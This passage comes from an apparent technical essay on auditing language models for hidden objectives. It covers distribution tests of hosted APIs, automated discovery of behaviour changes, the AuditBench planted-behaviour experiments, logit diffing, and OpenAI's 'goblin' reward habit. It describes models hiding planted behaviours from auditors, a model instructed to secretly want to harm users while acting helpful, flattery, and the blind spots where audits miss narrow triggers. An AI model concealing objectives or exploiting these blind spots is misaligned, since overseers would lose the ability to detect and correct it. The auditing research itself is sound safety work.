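where $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are two answers from one model and $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are two from the other. The function $\kappa$ is the *kernel*. If the models differ in features that the kernel covers, two answers from the same model are on average more similar than two from different models. The auditor needs to compute only the similarities, so the list of features can be enormous.

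For example, a single feature could be 1 for a recipe with chocolate and 0 for one without. If 5% of one set of recipes and 15% of the other contain chocolate, the three averages are 0.0025, 0.0225 and 0.0075, and the MMD is $0.0025+0.0225-0.015=0.01$, which is the square of the ten-point difference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this to a commercial question. Many companies host the same open model, and customers cannot see whether a host has altered it, for example by storing its weights at lower precision to save money. Gao and colleagues compared a host's answers with answers from the published weights. Their kernel, named after the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

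$$\kappa(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y_i'\},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length. "Beat two eggs" and "Beat three eggs" match at two positions out of three. To find out how large an MMD chance would produce, the researchers repeatedly drew both sets of answers from the reference model. When extra samples are expensive, an auditor can instead pool the two sets, shuffle them and split them again at random.

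In the main simulations, each test used 25 prompts to have a model continue short random Wikipedia passages in five languages. With ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against lower precision and against watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. It was much weaker against fp16, the mildest reduction in precision. A kernel that counts only identical answers as similar can in theory detect any difference, but it did worse with samples this small because it depends on exact repeats.

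Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted models from nine companies in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers accepted two levels of precision as legitimate and flagged a hosted model only if its answers differed from those of the published model at both levels. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's versions passed every test. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) These services have probably changed since 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

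The choice of kernel limits what the test can find. With the Hamming kernel, the MMD adds up squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. If "chocolate" always appeared at position ten, the ten-point difference would add 0.01 to the MMD. If it were equally likely to appear at any of 500 positions, the difference at each would be 0.02 percentage points, and the squares would add up to only 0.00002. So this kernel suits alterations that affect the whole text, but it could easily miss an occasional ingredient. A kernel that compared lists of ingredients would do better with chocolate, but the auditor would need some idea of where to look before choosing it.

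### Later tests of hosted models

A host could use a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when 20% of the answers came from another model, the MMD test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. Most hidden objectives would also affect only some answers, because their trigger conditions are rare. The study also found fairly large MMDs between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host.

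*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a quite different test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The auditor ranks that answer among many from their own copy of the model. If the host is running the same model, every rank should be equally likely. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic so that a dishonest host can't recognize the audit and answer it with the advertised model.

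*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) allows for a host that may still recognize some of the prompts. It tests the answers to each prompt separately and then combines the p-values with the Cauchy combination test, which averages $\tan(\pi(\tfrac12-p))$. This quantity is very large when $p$ is tiny, so strong evidence from a few prompts can decide the result even if the rest look normal. The same approach might suit a hidden objective that appears only in recipes, if some of the prompts ask for recipes.

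The cheapest of these tests uses prompts where two next tokens are almost tied, so that even a slight change in the model changes which one it outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that such prompts are easy to find for most of the hosted models tested, and that using them cuts the cost of detecting a change by a factor of 30. But the researchers select these prompts for their sensitivity, and an auditor can learn almost nothing about the model's preferences from a switch between two nearly tied tokens.

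### Why "different" is too weak a finding

A sensitive test can detect small differences between two versions of a model, but it can also detect differences that have nothing to do with a hidden objective. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for only 42 small steps on programming examples, and their test detected the change more than half the time on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Practically any update changes some probabilities, so the null hypothesis that the two versions are identical is almost always false, and a sufficiently general test will reject it given enough samples. The auditor then knows that the models differ, but not how, or whether the difference favours anything.

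Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) show in *Testing for LLM response differences* that even a trivial change in a prompt can produce a detectable difference in a model's answers. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct: "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" The model said yes 87.0% of the time. With "R.A." instead of "RA", it said yes 94.8% of the time. (The caption with these rates words the second question "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not be the only change.) Most people would consider the two questions the same, but an ordinary test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect this difference with about 210 answers to each.

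Acharyya and colleagues therefore replace the single baseline rate with a range. The null hypothesis becomes that the rate of "yes" for a new question lies within the range that harmless rewordings of the original produce. The user decides which rewordings are harmless. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose $m$ of the harmless rewordings at random and ask the model each one $r$ times.
2. Calculate the rate of "yes" for each rewording, $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m$.
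3. Ask the new question $r$ times as well and calculate its rate, $\hat p'$.
4. Find the smallest gap, $T=\min_j|\hat p_j-\hat p'|$, and report a difference if $T$ exceeds a threshold.

If $m$ is too small, the rewordings may not cover the whole range, and a harmless question can look unusual. If $m$ is too large for the number of answers, one of the estimates may land near $\hat p'$ by chance and hide a real difference. The values of $m$, $r$ and the threshold are chosen together, within a fixed budget of prompts.

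In the experiment, the harmless rewordings varied Fisher's title and name, replaced "was a" with "worked as a", and called him a biostatistician. The test rarely flagged "R.A.", but it usually detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". It also detected a change to "geneticist" when the budget was large enough.

The method needs many prompts to answer a yes-or-no question. Its guarantee of a false positive rate no higher than 10% applied only with a budget of at least two million prompts. The whole experiment took about 20 million, which cost around $200 with this small model. The theory also assumes that the rates for the rewordings are spread evenly over the range, and the measured rates were not. So far the method handles only answers with two possible values, though that would include whether a recipe contains chocolate.

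*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, applies a similar idea to variations in how companies run a model. Honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, all of which change the text, so the null hypothesis covers 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The method scores how surprising each answer is under the advertised model, and adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores average about zero. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. The cut-off for this count is set high enough to allow for every configuration in the set.

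*API-TAIL* gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits of 26 apparently honest hosted models. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% share of substituted answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The researchers compared it with an adapted MMD test on short answers only. The MMD test, calibrated on the same configurations, never detected that share there, because the legitimate configurations differ so much from each other that it needed a very high cut-off.

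However, *API-TAIL* would probably miss a mild hidden objective. If the advertised model puts chocolate in 1% of omelettes, a chocolate omelette is only slightly surprising under that model, well under three standard deviations. A model that raised the rate to 10% would produce more chocolate omelettes, but few of them would count as abnormal.

An auditor can also set a tolerance, as in the betting test by Richter and colleagues. Canonne and colleagues show how much this costs for a known distribution. To accept distances up to $u$ and detect those of at least $v$, the number of samples must grow roughly as

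$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{v^2}+\frac{k}{\log k}\max\left\{\frac{u}{v^2},\left(\frac{u}{v^2}\right)^2\right\}.$$

With a million categories and $v=0.1$, a tolerance of 0.05 raises the number of samples needed from 100,000 to about 1.9 million, with constants omitted. Only tolerances up to about 0.001 add little to that number. The tolerance also applies to the total change, whatever its kind, so a small preference for one company's products could fit within a tolerance meant for changes in punctuation.

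Allowing for rewordings can also hide a preference. In an invented example, an older model uses chocolate in 3% to 12% of omelettes, depending on how the user words the request, and in 3% for the plainest wording. If a new model uses it in 10% for the plainest wording, a test that allows for rewordings would accept the new model because 10% is within the older model's range. The auditor can avoid this by comparing the two models separately for each wording. If the new model uses chocolate more often for almost all of them, the variation between wordings can't explain the increase.

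## Finding and describing a difference nobody suspected

An auditor who knows that two models write different recipes still has to find out what the difference is, and should describe it in a sentence that other people can check, such as "the new model adds chocolate to recipes". A person or a language model reads a sample of outputs and proposes descriptions. This is fairly easy, because any two sets of recipes differ in many ways. But most of these differences are due to chance in the sample, and the auditor can't tell which ones by rereading the same recipes.

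### Why discovery and confirmation need separate data

Suppose the auditor compares 20 recipes from an older model with 20 from a new one, and that chocolate appears in 5% of the older model's recipes in the long run and 15% of the new one's (the figures in this example are invented). The chance that at least three more of the new model's 20 recipes than the older model's contain chocolate, which might be enough to notice, is about 38%. But if 1,000 other features each have a rate of 5% in both models, about 34 of them will also show a gap that large in the same direction. The auditor could end up with a list of about 35 features, including chocolate, cumin and baking paper, of which only chocolate reflects a real difference.

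A significance test on the same 40 recipes can't distinguish chocolate from the other features. Its p-value is correct only if the auditor picked the feature without looking at the counts, but this auditor picked every feature because of its count. A Bonferroni correction can't help either, because it requires the number of features under test, and nobody knows how many descriptions a reader of 40 recipes might have come up with.

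The usual solution is to set some of the outputs aside before anyone reads them. The auditor forms a hypothesis from the rest, writes it down, and tests it on the held-out outputs. The held-out recipes had no influence on the decision to test for chocolate, so the ordinary false positive rate applies again. An auditor who then changes the hypothesis, perhaps from "adds chocolate to recipes" to "adds chocolate to desserts", needs fresh outputs to test the new version.

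When dividing the outputs, the auditor should put all the answers to a prompt into the same part. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so if half the answers to a request for brownies go into each part, an oddity of that one request will appear in both and seem confirmed.

*AuditBench*, which introduces a collection of models with planted behaviours, also describes a search for behaviours that nobody had planted. A language model searched 11,060 transcripts of audits and flagged several, but only one reappeared reliably when the affected models were sampled again, about 17,000 times in total. In 2,240 of the transcripts, a model had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's reply. It had learned to do this because the training data mistakenly included users' messages among the examples to imitate. Correcting the data and retraining reduced the rate in the worst-affected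 model from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%.

### From grouped prompts to a tested sentence

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, turned this division into an automatic procedure for comparing two versions of a model:

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups on similar topics. Some collections come with groups, and for the others an algorithm forms them from embeddings of the prompts.
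2. Send each prompt to both models with the same sampling settings, and set some of each group's prompts aside.
3. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from the remaining prompts in a group, and ask it to describe in at most 100 words how their content differs. This produces one hypothesis per group.
4. Give a different language model the hypothesis and a single answer to a held-out prompt, without revealing which model wrote the answer. This judge returns a number from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the older model. Repeat this with equal numbers of answers from the two models.
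5. Test whether the older model's answers tend to score higher, and keep the hypotheses that pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%.

Grouping the prompts makes it easier to notice behaviours that only rare prompts trigger. If one prompt in fifty asks for a recipe, 20 pairs chosen at random will include no recipes about two thirds of the time, whereas 20 pairs from a group of recipe requests will all be recipes. The number of pairs seems to matter little, as Pope and colleagues got similar results with 10 and 30.

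They measure how well a hypothesis separates the models with the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". If $s_1$ is the judge's score for a random answer from the older model and $s_2$ its score for a random answer from the new one, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_1>s_2)+\tfrac12\,P(s_1=s_2).$$

An AUC of 0.5 means that the hypothesis is no help in telling the models apart, and an AUC of 1 means that every answer from the older model scores higher than every answer from the new one. The number of answers the judge has to score again follows an inverse-square law. With few ties, it is roughly

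$$N\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{3\,(\mathrm{AUC}-0.5)^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ depends on the false positive rate and $z_\beta$ on the power. For 135 hypotheses with a Bonferroni cut-off and 80% power, an AUC of 0.62 takes about 410 scored answers. (Benjamini–Hochberg needs fewer if many of the hypotheses are right.)

A mild preference produces a low AUC even when the hypothesis describes it correctly. If one model puts chocolate in 5% of its recipes and another in 15%, a perfect judge gets an AUC of only 0.55, because most recipes from both models contain no chocolate and get the same score. Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400 scored answers per hypothesis. If chocolate were the only real difference among 135 hypotheses, a test with 400 scored recipes would confirm it a little less than half the time, and one with 120 would do so about 6% of the time.

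The language model may also never propose chocolate, because it writes one description per group and other differences may be more obvious. If an update made a model friendlier in every answer, the description for the recipe group would probably be about friendliness. To reduce this risk, the procedure summarizes the themes of earlier hypotheses and prompts the language model for something different. In a test without that instruction, slightly more hypotheses passed and their average AUC was higher, but they repeated each other more. For an auditor looking for a hidden objective, the more varied list is probably still better.

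A hypothesis that passes may still be partly wrong. The judge scores the description as a whole, so "adds chocolate and uses more exclamation marks" would pass even if only the difference in exclamation marks were real. Many of the hypotheses that Pope and colleagues obtained combine several claims in this way. One description of how two models react to narcissistic statements had an AUC of 0.90, which fell to about 0.75 when the researchers shortened the description to its core. An auditor who wants to claim that a model adds chocolate should therefore test that claim separately, by counting how often chocolate appears in new recipes.

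### Recovering planted personas

To test whether the procedure recovers a known difference, Pope and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a copy of itself instructed to answer as a certain kind of person. They used 36 personas, such as someone who wants to become wealthy, a utilitarian, or a person with strong aesthetic preferences. They gave the models statements connected with each persona and asked whether they would say such things. For each persona, they looked at the hypotheses from the 35 groups about the other personas, and they repeated everything four times with new prompts.

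In one example, the copy had instructions to answer as a Hindu, and the prompt was a statement that attraction to people of the same gender is natural. The ordinary model agreed, cited science and added that it had no personal opinions as an AI. The copy wrote about the Vedas and dharma. The resulting hypothesis described answers "through a Hindu-dharma lens", which captures the planted difference well, although the prompts in that group were not about Hinduism.

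On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the test. Their mean AUC was 0.94 on held-out prompts from their own group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups, so most described something not specific to one topic. Another language model then judged whether each hypothesis described the planted persona. At least one did in every run, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a hypothesis.

The 65% is better evidence than the perfect record because, with 35 hypotheses per run, a judge that wrongly declared a match 5% of the time would find at least one false match in 83% of runs. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, this judge agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 77% of the time. Whether a sentence describes a persona is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and the true share of groups could be somewhat higher or lower.

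These personas were also unusually easy to detect. An instruction to answer as a moral nihilist applies to every request, so no trigger condition has to be found, and a persona should be most visible in answers to questions about opinions. The researchers had chosen the 36 from a larger set because they were concrete enough to appear in open-ended text. With an AUC of 0.94, a single answer is usually enough to identify the model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about detecting preferences that affect one answer in ten.

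### Side effects of real changes

Pope and colleagues also compared three small open models with altered versions of themselves: Llama 3.1 8B after training on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 8B after an edit to its weights replaced ten facts, and Llama 2 7B after other researchers trained it to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from three collections, and the table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

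| Change | Statements about opinions and personality (135 groups) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning text | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Some findings for the reasoning model were expected, such as more step-by-step analysis. The model also described itself as an AI without goals of its own and argued for human oversight more often, which was less obvious. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek-R1 learned this from human feedback and passed it on through the reasoning text.

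One of the ten edits made the model answer that a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. A stranger side effect was that the edited model often changed the subject to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures from those places. Nobody would have thought to check for mentions of Albania. A standard test that compares how likely each model is to begin with "yes" or "no" found an average shift of only about 1.5 percentage points, because the models differed mainly in what they wrote after that first word.

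The summary for the edited model also includes a more alarming theme, a greater willingness to justify harm or deception, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A language model wrote the themes from the hypotheses that had passed, and the themes themselves were not tested on held-out answers. One of the hypotheses behind this summary, about escaping from a restricted environment, had an AUC of 0.58, which is close to chance. I would treat the theme as a reason to run a targeted test, not as a finding.

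The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the judge. When the researchers replaced their usual judge with two other language models, the average for the edited model dropped from 29.3 per collection to 14.0 with one and 16.7 with the other. The p-values for the misconception questions are probably too small. There are only 817 of these questions, so the researchers took 20 to 100 answers to each, but the test treats all the scores as independent.

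### Prompt coverage

The results for the model trained to forget Harry Potter depended heavily on the choice of prompts. None of the 135 groups of opinion statements produced a hypothesis that passed, so an auditor with only those prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects. But when given sentence openings to complete, the model often left blanks, gave vague answers or got roles wrong after the training. This damage was mild (the highest AUC was 0.644) and appeared only where the model had to complete facts about people and things.

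The empty result for the opinion statements is also mildly reassuring, because the procedure had 135 chances in each run to produce a false difference and produced none that passed. Comparing a model with itself would be a better test for false alarms, since the two models here were not identical.

Some prompts reveal far more than others, and it is hard to guess which. In the persona experiment, statements about wanting a large following produced a correct description for 95% of the other personas, while statements about conservative politics did so for 41%. The persona opposed to LGBTQ rights was the hardest to recover, with correct descriptions from only 10% of the groups, perhaps because Gemini tended to avoid playing it. Yet the statements connected with that persona were among the best prompts for detecting the others, at 87%. Personas who supported gun rights or opposed abortion showed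 up mostly when the prompts were about related subjects.

The same is true of a hidden objective with a narrow trigger. Since the auditor doesn't know the trigger, the only general defence is to test a wide variety of prompts.

### Auditing agents with no list of suspects

*AuditBench* tests a more flexible approach, in which a language model acts as the auditor and decides what to ask. Each of the 14 behaviours comes in four versions, because the researchers used two ways of planting it (example conversations or documents describing it) and two ways of training the model not to confess. They told the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, so every success rate is based on 896 audits.

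Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool has another model write up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the suspect model and returns the results together. When the agent had to write such prompts one by one, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two thirds of those audits it never used the tool. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from running many varied prompts automatically, which an auditor who collects ordinary outputs can also do.

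Through conversation alone, the agent reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, including flattery, self-promotion, and attempts to build an emotional bond with the user. It also identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. Behaviours with narrow triggers were much harder to find. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws, and the agent found this in one of 16 audits. With the best tool, it found it in 15 of 16.

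A comparison with Petri, an open-source program that holds test conversations with a model, again shows the effect of prompt coverage. Petri's standard scenarios are largely about opportunities for serious sabotage. When the agent could also read summaries of Petri's conversations, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It detected models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but detected the concern for animals in 37 instead of 60. The agent relied on Petri's conversations and asked fewer questions of its own, so it mostly investigated what the scenarios covered.

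Good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right description. One model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent interpreted it as flattery and missed the planted behaviour. The two are easy to confuse because enthusiastic answers are often flattering. To tell them apart, the agent would have had to check whether the tone changed over the course of conversations in which there was nothing to praise.

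The success rates are hard to interpret because the agent could submit up to ten guesses per audit and needed only one to be correct. Another language model compared the guesses with the planted behaviour and was instructed to reject vague ones. But an experienced auditor might suggest flattery and deference to users for any model. To find out how much of the 35.5% comes from such safe guesses, one would have to run the same agent on clean models and count how often it guesses each behaviour. *AuditBench* does not report this false alarm rate. It does note that the original Llama model may have quirks of its own, which an agent could report correctly without getting credit.

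Submitting ten guesses would be reasonable in a real audit if a separate test followed. With a Bonferroni cut-off for ten hypotheses, confirming that the share of recipes with chocolate rose from 5% to 15% takes about 240 new recipes from each model, compared with 141 for a single hypothesis. Most of the difficulty is in including the right guess among the ten.

The gains from the best tool may not carry over to hidden objectives that arise by accident. They came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where the success rate rose above 80%. Among models trained on example conversations with the stronger method against confessing, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A preference like OpenAI's goblins came from a reward signal, so there are no documents describing it that a prompt could elicit. However, the auditor,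 Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better in every setting.

### Reading token probabilities

Everything so far works with text alone. *Diff Mining* uses a model's logits, the scores behind the probabilities of its next token. If $\ell_{\text{old}}(v\mid x)$ and $\ell_{\text{new}}(v\mid x)$ are the scores of token $v$ after the text $x$, then

$$\Delta(v\mid x)=\ell_{\text{new}}(v\mid x)-\ell_{\text{old}}(v\mid x)$$

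measures how much training has raised that token. An increase of 2.3 makes a token about ten times as likely relative to tokens whose scores stayed the same.

The method runs both models on a fixed collection of ordinary texts, such as 1,000 web pages, and looks at the first 30 positions in each. At every position it records the 100 tokens with the largest increase, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Training made the tokens near the top more likely almost everywhere, even in texts on unrelated subjects.

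The researchers tried this on the public model by Sheshadri and colleagues, whose objective is to score highly with reward models. None of the prompts asked for recipes or code. The top four tokens were forms of "AI", "Kotlin" was fifth and "chocolate" eighth, and "decimal" and "population" were also among the top tokens. Together, these words were related to at least a third of the 52 invented biases.

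This is possible because a sample of text shows only the token the model drew at each position, while the scores cover every token it could have drawn. Suppose, for illustration, that training raises the probability of "chocolate" in web text from one in ten million to one in a million. The word would almost certainly not appear in 30,000 tokens sampled from either the original or the trained model, but the scores would show the tenfold increase at every position. An auditor who can see the scores doesn't have to wait for the rare answer in which a preference affects the output.

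Prompt coverage still matters, though less than with sampled text. One invented bias is that reward models prefer Spanish answers that name a colour. Colour words appeared when the researchers ran the models on Spanish or multilingual text. A bias about writing probabilities as odds appeared on a set of school maths problems. Training seems to make some words more likely everywhere and others more likely only in certain contexts.

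A ranked list of words also doesn't fully describe a bias. "Chocolate" suggests recipes, but "Kotlin", a programming language, could mean that the model recommends Kotlin, avoids it, or writes it in an unusual way. The actual bias concerns one particular feature of Kotlin code. The researchers matched words to biases using the full list of biases. Someone without that list would probably have guessed the chocolate bias and missed several of the others.

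The words may also reflect what a model has read rather than what it does. This model learned about its biases from documents that mention chocolate and Kotlin many times, which could move both words up the list even if the model never acted on the biases. A more elaborate version of the method was used on another model, trained on false facts about cake baking and code comments. It sorted the tokens into separate topics for cake words and programming words, but also for fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. An auditor should therefore use the list to decide what to test, and then count how often the suspected feature appears in the model's answers.

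The comparison requires scores from both models, which must split text into the same tokens. Developers can get these scores for their own models, and anyone can get them for open models. Customers of a commercial model usually receive only text, so they must either use methods like those of Pope and colleagues, which need answers from both versions, or question the one model they can access.

### Differences that no single answer shows

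Both the pairwise descriptions and the word lists assume a reader could recognize the difference once somebody pointed it out. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, studied a case where this seems untrue. A small open model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, had hidden instructions saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, so it should act helpful and honest. It then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed every answer that contained words like "harm" or "secret", and every answer that a language model could distinguish from an ordinary reply.

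The test uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. For each answer $x$, it compares two probabilities:

$$\Lambda(x)=\log P(x\mid h_A)-\log P(x\mid h_B).$$

Here $h_A$ is the question preceded by a short description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and $h_B$ is the same question preceded by a neutral description. A positive value means the answer is more probable after the description of the harmful assistant. The test adds up the values for 30 answers to different questions.

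These totals separated the secretly harmful model from the same model without hidden instructions with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram asked language models directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 reached 0.48 and Olmo itself 0.36. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current ones might do better. The totals also distinguished the hidden objective of causing harm from that of becoming the user's closest friend, with an AUC of 0.88, so the base model was detecting more than the presence of a secret.

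Combining many outputs makes a difference easier to detect. In a related experiment, the model had instructions to love either owls or trains and wrote only sequences of numbers. The AUC for telling the two apart was 0.62 with one sequence and 0.96 with 30. If the values for the sequences are independent and normally distributed, adding them up should raise an AUC of 0.62 for one sequence to about 0.95 for 30, close to the observed result. But the method could not tell the wish to harm from the wish for friendship using number sequences (AUC 0.52).

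This method can only test an existing suspicion, because somebody has to write both descriptions in advance. To know what total is normal, the auditor also needs a clean model's answers to the same questions. The intentions came from instructions, not training, although Amram reports that the signal was still present after a second model had learned from such answers. The auditor also can't tell from a high total which words or choices in the 30 answers produced it.

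## When a regularity is evidence of an objective

An auditor who knows that a model puts chocolate in too many recipes still doesn't know why it does so. To get from the regularity to a hidden objective, the auditor has to defend four premises:

1. The regularity is real, and not a product of chance or of a biased judge.
2. The task does not explain it, because the requests left the choice open.
3. Ordinary habits do not explain it either. These include frequencies in the training text, a writing style, and preferences that most models share.
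4. An aim explains the choices better than the remaining alternatives do.

Large samples, held-out data and good baselines help with the first three, but they do little to show whether there is an aim. The mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models are a good test case for the argument, because OpenAI eventually traced them to their source and described how it did so.

### The goblins, premise by premise

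The 175% increase in ChatGPT's use of "goblin" after the launch of GPT-5.1 was almost certainly real. OpenAI gives no absolute counts, but ChatGPT writes so many responses that chance is a very unlikely explanation. One researcher had seen the word a few times before OpenAI counted it across ChatGPT, so the company didn't test the hunch only on the data that had suggested it.

It is less clear how much the task explains. A user who wants help with a fantasy game may well want goblins. The best clue was the concentration of the word under the Nerdy personality, whose 2.5% of responses contained 66.7% of the mentions. The factor of 78 given earlier compares this with the other 97.5% of responses, which contained 33.3% of the mentions:

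$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx\frac{26.7}{0.342}\approx 78.$$

Some of this factor could come from the task. The Nerdy prompt told the model to undercut pretension "through playful use of language", which came close to requiring playful metaphors. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk about fantasy games more than others do. Traffic statistics can't separate these explanations from a preference the model acquired in training. One could separate them by sending the same requests, with and without the Nerdy prompt, to versions of the model from before and after the training.

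OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across users. This rules out a uniform trend, but a model could also have learned from ordinary text that nerdy people mention goblins. The company's training records are better evidence, because mentions of the creatures rose during reinforcement learning. Associations learned from text can't explain that rise by themselves, although training may have amplified them.

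The same records show that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the ratio between the two rates barely changed during the training that OpenAI tracked. If the samples resembled real traffic, that training can't have created the factor of 78, most of which must have come from the prompt itself or from earlier training. The concentration of goblins helped the investigators look in the right place, but it doesn't measure how strong the reward's effect was.

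There is fairly good evidence that the reward pushed towards creature words. It tended to score outputs containing them higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, whereas a reward unrelated to creature words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that can produce this percentage is 21, with 16 in favour, and an unrelated reward would reach 16 or more about 1.3% of the time.

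The habit continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used the creature words even more than GPT-5.4. It had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the model's fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a model's own answers, some of them with goblins, become training examples that make the word even more common.

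The goblins do not show that the model had a hidden objective, because a rewarded habit of style explains them. A reward made certain words more probable, and later training probably copied them. This explanation does not require the model to have a goal, and the goblins served nobody's interests. The model could still have been pursuing high scores and using goblins to get them, since OpenAI does not describe a test of that, but none of OpenAI's evidence requires this more elaborate explanation.

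An outside auditor could have established much less:

| Question | What OpenAI used | What an outsider could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Did the word become more common? | ChatGPT traffic before and after a launch | Send the same requests to both versions while both are available |
| Where does it appear? | Traffic sorted by personality | Select each personality and collect answers |
| Did training increase it? | Mention rates over the course of training | Give the text of the Nerdy prompt to older models and to other developers' models |
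| Which part of training? | Reward scores and fine-tuning data | Nothing comparable |

The one public clue was a line against creature words that OpenAI had added to the instructions for Codex, which users could read on their own computers. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. He reasoned that because such prompts are usually as short as possible, the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. He was right about the regularity, but the instruction contained no hint of the reward that caused it.

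### More samples of the same kind

An outsider who can't see the training records might try to make up for it with more outputs. Bayes' rule shows when this is futile. Let $O$ be the hypothesis that an objective causes the regularity, $H$ the hypothesis that a habit does, and $D$ the outputs. Then

$$\frac{P(O\mid D)}{P(H\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid O)}{P(D\mid H)}\cdot\frac{P(O)}{P(H)}.$$

Suppose both hypotheses predict chocolate in 10% of omelettes, and the auditor finds it in 100 of 1,000. Each hypothesis gives these outputs a probability proportional to $0.1^{100}\cdot 0.9^{900}$, so the first fraction on the right is exactly 1. If the auditor considered a habit 20 times as likely as an objective beforehand, the odds are still 20 to 1, and they would be the same after a million omelettes. The 1,000 omelettes are still overwhelming evidence against an ordinary model that uses chocolate in 1%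 of omelettes, because they are more than $10^{62}$ times as probable under either hypothesis as under that model.

A few answers to the right requests can shift the odds much more. Suppose the auditor finds a new kind of request for which a model with the objective would make the suspected choice 60% of the time, and a model with the habit would make it 10% of the time. Each answer with that choice multiplies the odds in favour of an objective by 6, and each answer without it multiplies them by $0.4/0.9$, or about 0.44. Ten answers, six of them with the choice, multiply the odds by about 1,820, which moves the auditor from 20 to 1 against an objective to 91 to 1 in favour.

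The difficulty is in finding such requests, and in knowing what a habit would really predict for them.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The problem also arises with people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can infer what people want from what they do, given that people are not fully rational. They describe an agent by a *reward function* $R$, which is how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the resulting *policy*, $\pi=p(R)$, which is what the agent does in each situation.

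Suppose that a model can write a chocolate omelette or a cheese omelette and always writes the chocolate one. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Value of chocolate | Value of cheese | How the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It takes the option with the highest value |
| −1 | 0 | It takes the option with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | It writes chocolate whatever the values are |

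A model that dislikes chocolate and always picks what it dislikes would write the same recipes as one that likes chocolate and picks what it likes, although the first model sounds absurd. A model that values neither option would pick chocolate purely out of habit.

Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help identify its reward function, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

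Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function makes that program produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each explanation in the table takes little more to specify than the policy, so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in any explanation, including the true one, also gives another that is about as simple and has the opposite goal.

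They also argue, less formally, that any sensible account of human goals and biases is far more complex than trivial explanations like these. This may not apply to a model with a simple preference for chocolate. But even if the explanations are only equally simple, we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

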